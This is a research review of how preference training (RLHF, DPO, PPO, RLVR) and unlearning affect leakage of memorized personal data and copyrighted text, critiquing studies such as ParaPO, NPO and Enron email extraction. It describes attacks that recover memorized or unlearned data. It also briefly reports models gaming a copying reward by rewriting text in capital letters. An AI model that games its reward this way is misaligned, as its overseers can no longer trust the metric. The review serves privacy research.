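Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) report in *More RLHF, More Trust?* that RLHF increased privacy leakage by 12% on average. They used Llama-7B and three Pythia base models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and tuned them on about 100,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset. They first trained each model with SFT on the preferred responses. Starting from that checkpoint, they ran PPO and DPO separately, so that each could be compared with SFT alone. Most of the increase in leakage occurred during PPO and DPO rather than SFT.

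The privacy test consists of 1,800 prompts, 100 for each of 18 kinds of personal information. In an example from the 2024 version of the paper, a system prompt tells the model that phone numbers are private and not to reveal them. The user then lists four people with their phone numbers and asks for the number of one of them, which the model gives.

The prompt contained the answer, so the test does not measure memorization. Some of the 1,800 details come from the Enron corpus, a large set of emails that US regulators released while investigating the energy company Enron. Pythia's pretraining data includes those emails, but the model can copy a phone number from the prompt without recalling it from training. A leak depends on both compliance and recall, and this test mostly varies compliance. Its results are about personal information in the conversation and are not evidence that RLHF makes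 models reveal more training data.

The 12% increase in leakage is probably relative. Li and colleagues also report a 31% improvement on a test of moral judgment, where the average error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39.3%, a drop of 31% relative to the starting rate. If they calculated leakage the same way, a model that initially leaked in 50% of cases would end up leaking in 56%.

Differences in learning rate don't obviously explain why PPO and DPO had more effect than SFT. For the smallest Pythia model, PPO used four times the learning rate of SFT, but DPO used the same rate as SFT. For the two largest models, all three methods used the same rate.

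### Does helpfulness explain the rise?

Li and colleagues suggest that training on preference comparisons, especially those about helpfulness, makes a model more likely to follow the user's immediate request without improving its understanding of why privacy matters. This fits the design of the test, in which the system prompt forbids an answer that the user requests. Training on general-purpose preferences rewards satisfying the user far more often than it rewards withholding personal information such as a phone number.

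But the same result could come from a model that had got better at the task. A small base model may ignore the question or give the number of the wrong person on the list, and neither failure counts as a leak. Tuning that taught it to answer questions accurately would raise leakage even if its tendency to obey the system prompt had not changed. Running the same prompts without the privacy instruction would help separate the two explanations. If correct answers rose just as much in that test, the increase in leakage would be due to the model's greater skill at the task.

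Sharpening may also have contributed. Li and colleagues found that each model's outputs became more predictable after SFT and again after PPO or DPO, but they measured this on prompts from their toxicity test, not on the privacy prompts.

They also did not train separate models on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which would directly test their explanation. They used an approximation based on loss gradients to estimate how much individual training examples contributed to the change. Such estimates can suggest which examples to remove, but confirming the estimates would require retraining without those examples.

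In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea in a controlled experiment. They had GPT-4o mini write a pair of responses to each of 3,000 requests for an office assistant, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document. Both responses solved the task equally well, but in one the assistant used whatever emails and files it judged relevant, and in the other it asked permission before looking at them. They then fine-tuned copies of the same models on one set of responses or the other.

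On PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 scenarios in which an assistant must decide whether it is appropriate to share information, models trained on the permissive responses lost 70.2% of their original accuracy on average, while those trained on the cautious ones lost less than 1.5%. The permissive models also lost about 15% on a second benchmark, which tests whether an assistant brings up details from earlier conversations where they don't belong. None of the training examples contained a privacy violation, since an office assistant may reasonably read its user's calendar. The models apparently learned to use any information they could access, as a general habit.

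This makes the explanation by Li and colleagues more plausible, because ordinary training data evidently can make a model handle details in its context less carefully. It also narrows the explanation, because usefulness by itself did not cause the damage. The two sets of responses were equally useful but differed in whether the assistant used personal information without asking. A preference dataset might reward or discourage that behavior, depending on what the raters saw. Goel and colleagues used SFT throughout, so they did not test whether comparisons have the same effect.

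Real datasets produced smaller drops. Fine-tuning on conversations about emotional situations reduced two GPT models' PrivacyLens accuracy by 20% to 24%, and customer support conversations reduced it by 17% to 19%. School mathematics problems caused almost no drop. Scores on a standard test of harmful behaviour moved by at most 2% after the emotional and customer support training, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop in PrivacyLens accuracy.

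### Recall or a good guess?

Tests of recall from training have a different weakness. The prompt may contain cues that let a model guess a detail. For example, a model may guess an email address from a person's name and employer.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the apparent recall comes from such cues. For a target detail $s$ and a prompt $p$, they define the cue as

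$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|},$$

where LCS is the length of the longest run of characters that the two share, after some clean-up for each type of detail, and $|s|$ is the length of the target. Suppose the target is a ten-digit phone number and the prompt contains the same office's fax number, which differs only in the last digit. The two share a run of nine digits, so the cue is 0.9. A correct answer in that case is weak evidence of memorization.

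One study tested three multilingual base models with up to 13 billion parameters on names, email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each detail in its training data, the 13B model produced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. In most of the successful cases, the prompt made the answer easy to guess.

| Detail | Correct completions | Average cue when correct | Average cue when wrong |
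|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Among email addresses with a cue below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Prompts that gave a person's name and asked for the email address worked even less often, and about 80% of the correct answers were predictable combinations of a name and a common provider such as Gmail. The models also correctly completed some addresses that were not in their training data, so guessing alone can produce a correct result.

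Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated memorization of personal information. Their evidence is good for models like the ones they tested, which were fairly small by current standards, but their method errs toward underestimating memorization. It counts a success only when the prompt gives few cues to the answer, so it can miss an address that the model memorized but that also follows a convention. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT extracted personal details on a much larger scale without supplying anyone's name.

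Even in these models, recall without cues was rare. Luo and colleagues asked for lists of phone numbers or email addresses without naming anyone and collected 20,000 responses for each language and type of detail. The 13B model's output included 2,074 real phone numbers and 140 real email addresses, under 0.3% of what it produced. Some belonged to organisations rather than private individuals, and some of the phone numbers may have matched by chance. The low rate makes this a poor way to find a particular person's number, but it can still reveal some people's numbers.

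The study covers only pretrained models, so it doesn't show how tuning changes any of these rates. Tuning could also make a model better at applying naming conventions, so a before-and-after comparison should report results separately for details that can be guessed from the prompt and for other details. A correct guess reveals a person's address just as recall does, but the distinction matters for prevention because removing an address from the training data doesn't stop a model from guessing it.

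### Fine-tuning that brings details back

*The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning a model on a small number of real pairs of names and personal details made it reveal other people's details from its training data. The effect appeared in open models and in GPT-3.5, which had been through RLHF. It resembles the later result with novels.

Guessing is a concern here too, since fine-tuning on pairs of names and addresses also teaches the naming convention. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *Sleeping Secrets*. They fine-tuned a small model that had earlier trained on 100 Enron names and addresses, then partly lost access to them during further training on unrelated text. Fine-tuning raised the share of addresses it produced from 42% to 63%. They then applied the same weight changes to a matching model that had never seen the 100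 pairs, and its share stayed at 13%.

The 13% is a useful estimate of how many Enron addresses a model can get right without having seen them. The other model's 21-point rise must depend on its earlier training, because the weight changes were identical. The effect shrank sharply when the researchers replaced the real pairs with random ones that followed no convention. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped most when the model could combine what it had memorized with a pattern.

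Deliberate removal of memorized details was harder to undo with fine-tuning. The researchers also tested models that had gone through unlearning with negative preference optimization, a method related to DPO that trains only on unwanted responses. Fine-tuning raised recovery from 71.0% to 71.3% after moderate unlearning and left it at 32.0% after stronger unlearning. So how a model lost access to a detail affects how easily someone can recover it.

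### Reinforcement learning on unrelated facts

Both of those studies used supervised fine-tuning, as did the experiments with novels. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, instead used reinforcement learning for the final step. They started with three instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), and trained each with RLVR on 1,052 short factual questions, many about obscure people and things. A response that contained the correct answer earned a reward of 1, and any other non-empty response earned 0.1.

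The questions contained no email addresses. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe them as free of personal information, although their example asks for a named person's date of birth, which comes from Wikipedia.

Before and after training, they asked each model for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees. They had first removed every address that followed an obvious pattern, such as first name, dot, last name, or first initial and last name. This deals with much of the problem Luo and colleagues raised. They phrased the question five ways, gave each model ten attempts at each phrasing, and scored it by the highest share of addresses it recalled. They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses they knew.

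| Model | Recalled out of 200, before | Recalled out of 200, after | Real addresses listed, before | Real addresses listed, after | Refusals, before | Refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 (0.005) | 10 (0.050) | 0 | 16 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 (0.050) | 27 (0.135) | 5 | 65 | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 (0.155) | 74 (0.370) | 50 | 83 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Qwen3-8B produced nine more addresses, a tenfold increase, while DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 43 more, a smaller relative increase.

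Most of this increase came from better recall rather than a greater willingness to answer, at least as Zhang and Mireshghallah measured it. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused as often as before but recalled more than twice as many addresses. Qwen3-8B's answer rate rose from about 14% to about 19%, far too little to account for the tenfold rise. In the test by Li and colleagues, the number was in the prompt, so the test mainly measured whether the model would disclose it. The two studies used different models and training, so they are not a controlled comparison, but together they show that each kind of leakage can rise for reasons largely unrelated to the other.

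The refusal figures are rough because the researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it contained one of a fixed list of phrases, such as "I cannot". A reply that Enron no longer exists, or one that gave a made-up placeholder, would not count. If training replaced such evasive answers with real attempts, recall would appear to improve.

#### Were the models guessing?

Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked about 100 fictional employees to check whether the models had merely become more likely to invent addresses. They assigned each employee an address made from a fragment of the name and a two-digit number. No model produced any of these addresses before or after training.

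This control is weaker than it looks because a model would have to guess an arbitrary two-digit number to get an address right, so its score should be near zero however much it guesses. Some of the real addresses may be easier. For example, a model could easily guess an address that uses "jeff" for someone listed as Jeffrey, but the filter for obvious patterns doesn't remove it. A better control would use realistic addresses of the same kinds as the 200 targets, for people absent from the training data. Comparing the model with an unexposed one, as *Sleeping Secrets* does, would be better still but is impractical for a model of this size.

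The lists of addresses have a similar problem. Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that cues can't explain them, because the request names nobody. But the models wrote a name alongside each address and could have derived one from the other. The filter for obvious patterns applied only to the 200 targets, so a model could have produced real addresses by remembering who worked at Enron and following its usual format. About 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real, both before and after training, which is consistent with better recall of either addresses or names.

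Guessing still seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. With the obvious patterns removed, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 74 of 200 addresses, though its training had taught it nothing about how Enron formed them. The evidence for recall is good in that model and weaker in Qwen3-8B, where the increase is nine addresses.

#### Limits of the result

The figures after training come from the checkpoint with the highest recall, out of about 65 that the researchers would have tested in a full run. Choosing that checkpoint exaggerates the rise, but a rise from 31 addresses to 74 is too large for this to be the main cause. The rise from 1 to 10 could be noticeably smaller at an average checkpoint.

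All of this evidence also depends on one collection of emails, the Enron corpus, which has been public for two decades, exists in many copies, and repeats the same addresses across many messages. Preference optimization would probably have a different effect on how readily a model reveals a phone number that appeared on only one web page, if the model had memorized it at all.

The training differed from ordinary preference optimization in two ways that probably matter. It had no KL penalty, and its reward did not come from human preferences. The reward encouraged models to try to retrieve obscure facts about named people, which is close to the test task. Human raters, by contrast, might well mark down a response that gives out a private address. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make memorized personal details easier to extract, but not that RLHF usually does.

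The study also does not show whether reinforcement learning was necessary to raise recall. Zhang and Mireshghallah did not compare it with SFT on the same 1,052 questions, or with reinforcement learning on a task that requires no recall, such as school mathematics. If SFT had raised recall just as much, the cause would be practice at answering such questions. If training on mathematics had also done so, the cause would be more general, such as sharpening.

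### The missing test of DPO

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of general-purpose DPO, or of RLHF, on personal details that a model memorized in pretraining. The closest work concerns other data or uses preferences written to protect privacy.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* does separate the effect of DPO from that of SFT. One of its datasets is a set of private discharge summaries from a German hospital. After SFT on these summaries, the researchers ran DPO on pairs in which the rejected response was the original text and the preferred response was the same text with personal details masked. They then gave each model the words before a patient's or doctor's name and sampled 32 continuations. These are the total numbers of correct names.

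| Model | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82 | 71 | 42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 164 | 133 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 478 | 226 | 14 |

The base models had never seen the reports, so their scores must come from guessing common names or from clues in the text. All three models scored higher before SFT than after it. DPO then lowered the 8B model's score far below what guessing had achieved, which suggests that the model learned to stop writing names in this kind of document. It may also have lost some memorized names, but the counts can't show that. They also don't show what DPO would do with preference comparisons about accuracy and tone.

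*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* takes a similar approach with invented identifiers. The researchers added pairs to a general-purpose DPO dataset in which the rejected response revealed an identifier and the preferred one did not. In a two-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability per token in the hidden part of an identifier fell from −7.3 without the extra pairs to between −11.8 and −31.9 with them. But the model without the extra pairs had never been trained on the identifiers, so the drop shows only that the training made unfamiliar strings even less likely, and doesn't establish that it can suppress memorized ones. The researchers also did not try to extract the identifiers.

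The checkpoints that Li and colleagues trained would be well suited to the missing test. Their Pythia models have a base version, an SFT version, and separate PPO and DPO versions that start from the same point, and the pretraining data includes the Enron emails. If the prompt left out the list of phone numbers and asked for Enron addresses that a model could not easily guess, the test would measure recall instead of compliance.

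## Preference training designed to reduce copying

Most of the preference data discussed so far rewarded helpfulness, harmlessness or general quality, so any effect on copying was incidental. A few researchers have instead penalized copying during training. Their experiments test cause more directly, because they show how far copying falls when a model is trained against it. Some also show whether the memorized text is still in the weights afterwards.

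### How ParaPO works

Chen and colleagues developed Paraphrase Preference Optimization (ParaPO), which begins by finding passages that the model has memorized. They drew a million documents from the web portion of the Pile, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each, and compared the next 32 tokens it generated with the original text. They kept the 16,000 passages with the closest matches.

In the second step, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct paraphrases each passage. One memorized passage, from a medical center's job advertisement, begins "Located in Nashville, Tennessee" and mentions "teaching, discovery and patient care". In the paraphrase, these phrases become "Situated in Nashville, Tennessee" and "education, innovation, and healthcare".

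The third step is DPO, with the paraphrase as the preferred text and the memorized passage as the rejected one. There is no prompt, so the loss covers all 96 tokens of the memorized passage, including its opening. Training runs for two epochs on 16,000 pairs in batches of 64, which is only about 500 updates.

Suppose the model starts by giving the memorized passage a log-probability of −100 and the paraphrase −250. The model and its frozen reference copy are still identical, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. After some training, the memorized passage has fallen to −125 and the paraphrase to −255. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Chen and colleagues used, the loss is now

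$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (-5) - 0.1 \times (-25)\big) = -\log \sigma(2) \approx 0.13.$$

The paraphrase has also become less likely, which is another case of likelihood displacement, but the memorized passage is still far more likely than the paraphrase. If the drop of 25 in log-probability is spread evenly over the 96 tokens, a 32-token continuation becomes about 4,000 times less likely.

### Results on Llama 3.1 and two controls

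ParaPO's training data contained none of the test excerpts. Chen and colleagues also trained two control versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with SFT on the paraphrases alone and one with ParaPO on randomly chosen web passages. The untuned model's book score differs slightly from the 16.0% in their comparison with Tülu 3.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Web excerpts continued | Book excerpts continued | Overlap in creative writing | Quotations given on request |
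|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT on paraphrases | 31.9% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| ParaPO on random passages | 24.4% | 12.6% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| ParaPO on memorized passages | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

Preference training with ParaPO clearly reduced copying, and the effect extended from web pages to books and creative writing. It also nearly eliminated the useful ability to recite quotations on request. The model recited 26.5% of requested quotations before training and 1.5% afterwards, although the training data contained no such requests. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning fell by about three to five points.

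In the control run, SFT on paraphrases alone lowered the book score by less than four points and left the creative writing score unchanged, so most of ParaPO's effect seems to come from the comparison with the rejected passage. The control is imperfect because the two runs also differed in learning rate and in how many weights were adjusted. But the SFT recipe was strong enough to have an effect, since it cut the reasoning score of another model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 67.1 to 21.8.

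The control with random passages tests whether the rejected text has to be memorized. For books it apparently does, because random passages produced only 3 of the 14 points of improvement. For web pages they produced 9 of the 11.8 points, so most of that drop does not depend on selecting memorized text, possibly because a chat model wrote all the paraphrases. Training against ordinary web prose and towards a chat model's prose could make web text less likely whether or not the model had memorized it.

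To examine the weights more directly, Chen and colleagues compared the likelihood of 10,000 web documents outside the training set before and after ParaPO. Most documents' likelihoods changed little, but many of the documents that were most likely under the base model became noticeably less likely. This is consistent with a specific effect on memorized text, but it is not conclusive because the comparison had no matched control text.

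ParaPO had a milder effect on Qwen2.5 7B. Copying fell from 35.3% to 29.5% for web excerpts and from 31.0% to 12.5% for quotations, with no overall loss on the other ability tests. The reduction in copying and the loss of ability therefore both vary by model.

### A switch in the system prompt

Chen and colleagues then tried to keep the model able to quote while reducing unwanted copying. They added a system prompt to each training pair, chosen at random from "Copying: No" and "Copying: Yes". The paraphrase was the preferred text under "No", as before, and the memorized passage was preferred under "Yes". They mixed these pairs in equal parts with general preference data and trained the finished Tülu 3 8B on the result.

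| Version of Tülu 3 8B | Web excerpts continued | Book excerpts continued | Overlap in creative writing | Quotations given on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Original, with an instruction to be original | 16.0% | 1.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| ParaPO without a switch | 15.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| ParaPO with a switch, copying discouraged | 7.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
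| ParaPO with a switch, copying allowed | 16.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

The last two rows come from the same weights. Changing one word in the system prompt raised quotation recall from 10.5% to 27.5%, almost its original level, and more than doubled the share of web excerpts that the model continued. Neither the system prompt nor the request contains the quotation, so it must have been stored in the weights. The training made recitation depend on the system prompt, but the text is still available to anyone who can edit that prompt.

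It is less certain how much memorized text a model retains after ordinary ParaPO, which has no switch. In the switchable version, about half of the paraphrase pairs rewarded copying, which may have helped preserve the model's ability to recite. Ordinary ParaPO has no such pairs and could have weakened the stored text more. Its drop in quotations to 5.5% doesn't show how much text remains, because the switchable model scored 10.5% when copying was discouraged and still had the text.

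The switchable model wrote worse answers only when copying was discouraged. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests answer quality, fell from 32.8 to 23.9 with copying discouraged but was 34.8 with copying allowed.

ParaPO targets copied wording, and other kinds of copying mostly remained after training. On story-writing prompts, the share of Tülu's stories that reproduced several events from an existing book fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, while the share that reproduced several characters rose from 5.9% to 6.4%.

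### Rewards for writing something different

In an earlier paper, *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, Kassem (2023) used reinforcement learning to discourage GPT-Neo models from copying training data. Each model received 50 tokens of a training passage and wrote the next 50. Training used PPO with a KL penalty and rewarded continuations for being unlike the original. The passages came from a public extraction benchmark whose designers chose text that is easy to extract.

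The models first learned to write the same continuation in capital letters, which a test for exact matches would have counted as free of copying. With more training they changed single names and numbers, and later they rewrote whole phrases.

Kassem instead used BLEU, a score for shared word sequences, and counted a continuation as a near-copy if it scored 75% or more. On the held-out passages, near-copies fell from 910 to 497 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 1,036 to 321 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's continuations also became less fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose from 1.92 to 4.46.

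PPO reduced copying, but a user could get much of it back by including more of the document in the prompt. With the shorter prompt, the larger model's average BLEU score fell from 73% before training to 38% after. With another 100 tokens of the document, it fell from 89% to 55%. Some of the remaining similarity could be good guessing, since Kassem did not test passages from outside the training data.

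Later work has mostly used DPO. *Punishing Memory, Rewarding Amnesia* (Jeong, 2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, rewarded non-memorized outputs over memorized ones and cut a fine-tuned model's memorization rate by an average of 88% across sampling temperatures, without a significant loss of performance. This supports ParaPO's finding that preference training can reduce copying, though the lower rate could again mean either that the model lost the memorized text or that it learned not to output it.

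The choice of preferred response can matter a great deal. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five public-domain novels for 20 epochs, because the original model had memorized little of them. They then ran DPO on 800 pairs. In half, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was the model's closest copy of the book. In the other half, the preferred response was a correct answer to a factual question about the book and the rejected one was a refusal, to keep the model useful.

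The average share of a passage that the model copied fell from 26.3% to 0.2%, and all 36 perfect copies disappeared. But 58% of its answers to the factual questions became repetitive loops, even though half of the training pairs had rewarded good answers to such questions. With Mistral 7B, the figure was 10% to 14%. A copying score can therefore be near zero partly because the model no longer writes properly, and this can't be detected from the copying score alone.

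Alshehyari and colleagues also stored all of DPO's changes in a LoRA adapter and left the fine-tuned weights unchanged. Anyone who has the files can remove the adapter and get back the model that reproduces text from the novels.

### Negative preference optimization

DPO needs a preferred response, but for a passage that a model should simply forget there may be no obvious one. Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred response and keeps only the rejected one. It belongs to a group of methods called unlearning, which try to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the whole model. As *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives it, the loss for one unwanted response is

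$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

NPO's loss falls as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. An older method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and keeps pushing the response's probability down at full strength, which can wreck the model. NPO multiplies that push by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. If the log-probability has fallen by 25 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight is about 0.15. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) points out a drawback of NPO, which is that it gives the model no example of what to write instead.

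To compare NPO with ParaPO, Chen and colleagues used NPO to unlearn the books in their book test. The share of book excerpts that Llama 3.1 8B continued fell from 15.6% to zero, but the share for web pages fell only from 33.4% to 28.3%. Overlap in creative writing went from 17.3% to 17.7%. Quotations fell from 26.5% to 17.0%, so the effect extended somewhat beyond the targeted books, but it was much narrower than ParaPO's.

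NPO's zero on books is not directly comparable with ParaPO's 1.6%, because NPO was trained on the book collection used in the test. The scores outside that collection are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that a developer could use NPO to remove one known book, while ParaPO is better suited to reducing copying in general. The difference may come from the range of training passages, since Chen and colleagues did not run NPO on ParaPO's 16,000 web passages.

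### Does the reduction survive further training?

Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the ParaPO models further, so it is unknown whether copying would return as it did when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on other novels. In their experiments on Tülu 3, ParaPO was the last stage of tuning. Zhang and Mireshghallah found that reinforcement learning on harmless facts made memorized email addresses easier to extract, so running such training after ParaPO might undo some of the reduction in copying.

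The closest evidence comes from unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 7B chat model trained on facts about 200 invented authors and used negative preference optimization (NPO) and two other methods to make it unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on harmless questions and checked whether it could again give the forgotten authors' full names. Fine-tuning on questions that asked for other authors' names restored the forgotten names more effectively than fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or jobs.

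The form of the fine-tuning questions therefore mattered more than their subject. An invented full name is very hard to guess, so if the model produces it again after unlearning, that is good evidence that the model had kept it. Yoon and colleagues reduced this recovery by rewording the unwanted examples in many ways before unlearning them. ParaPO's memorized passages already vary widely in form, which might make its reduction in copying more durable, but this would need a direct test.

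*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested a version of NPO designed to resist this kind of recovery. Harmless fine-tuning still raised the model's score on forgotten knowledge to 58%, although the paper's own method resisted recovery better. *Sleeping Secrets*, by contrast, found that fine-tuning barely increased the recovery of email addresses after NPO. The difference may depend on how closely the fine-tuning examples resemble the forgotten data and how strongly the model unlearned that data.

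Unlearned information can sometimes be recovered without further training. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on invented personal details and then applied five unlearning methods, including NPO. Unlearning can make the correct letter or digit in a postcode the least likely one. They recovered up to 97% of the postcodes after gradient ascent with a KL penalty by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step, and they saw similar effects with other methods. This attack requires the model's exact probabilities, so it matters most for open models.

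### Personal details need different pairs

ParaPO is poorly suited to protecting personal information. A good paraphrase preserves the meaning of a passage, so it also preserves any phone number in it, just as the rewritten job advertisement kept "Nashville, Tennessee". The number then appears in both the preferred and the rejected text, so the pair does little to train the model to withhold it.

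The German hospital experiment avoids this problem by masking personal details in the preferred text. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* also supplied the first letter of each name in a stronger version of its attack. Under this attack, Llama 3.1 8B with greedy decoding produced 48 correct names after SFT and 3 after DPO. The base model produced 83, so most of this drop could again reflect a general tendency to avoid writing names.

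The benefit was smaller and less consistent for the 1B model. Across several training runs, the same attack found an average of about 46 names after SFT and 31 after DPO, but the SFT runs varied by about 26 either way. When the researchers counted a match with any name in the dataset, the averages were about 9,800 and 6,900, so most of the leakage remained after DPO.
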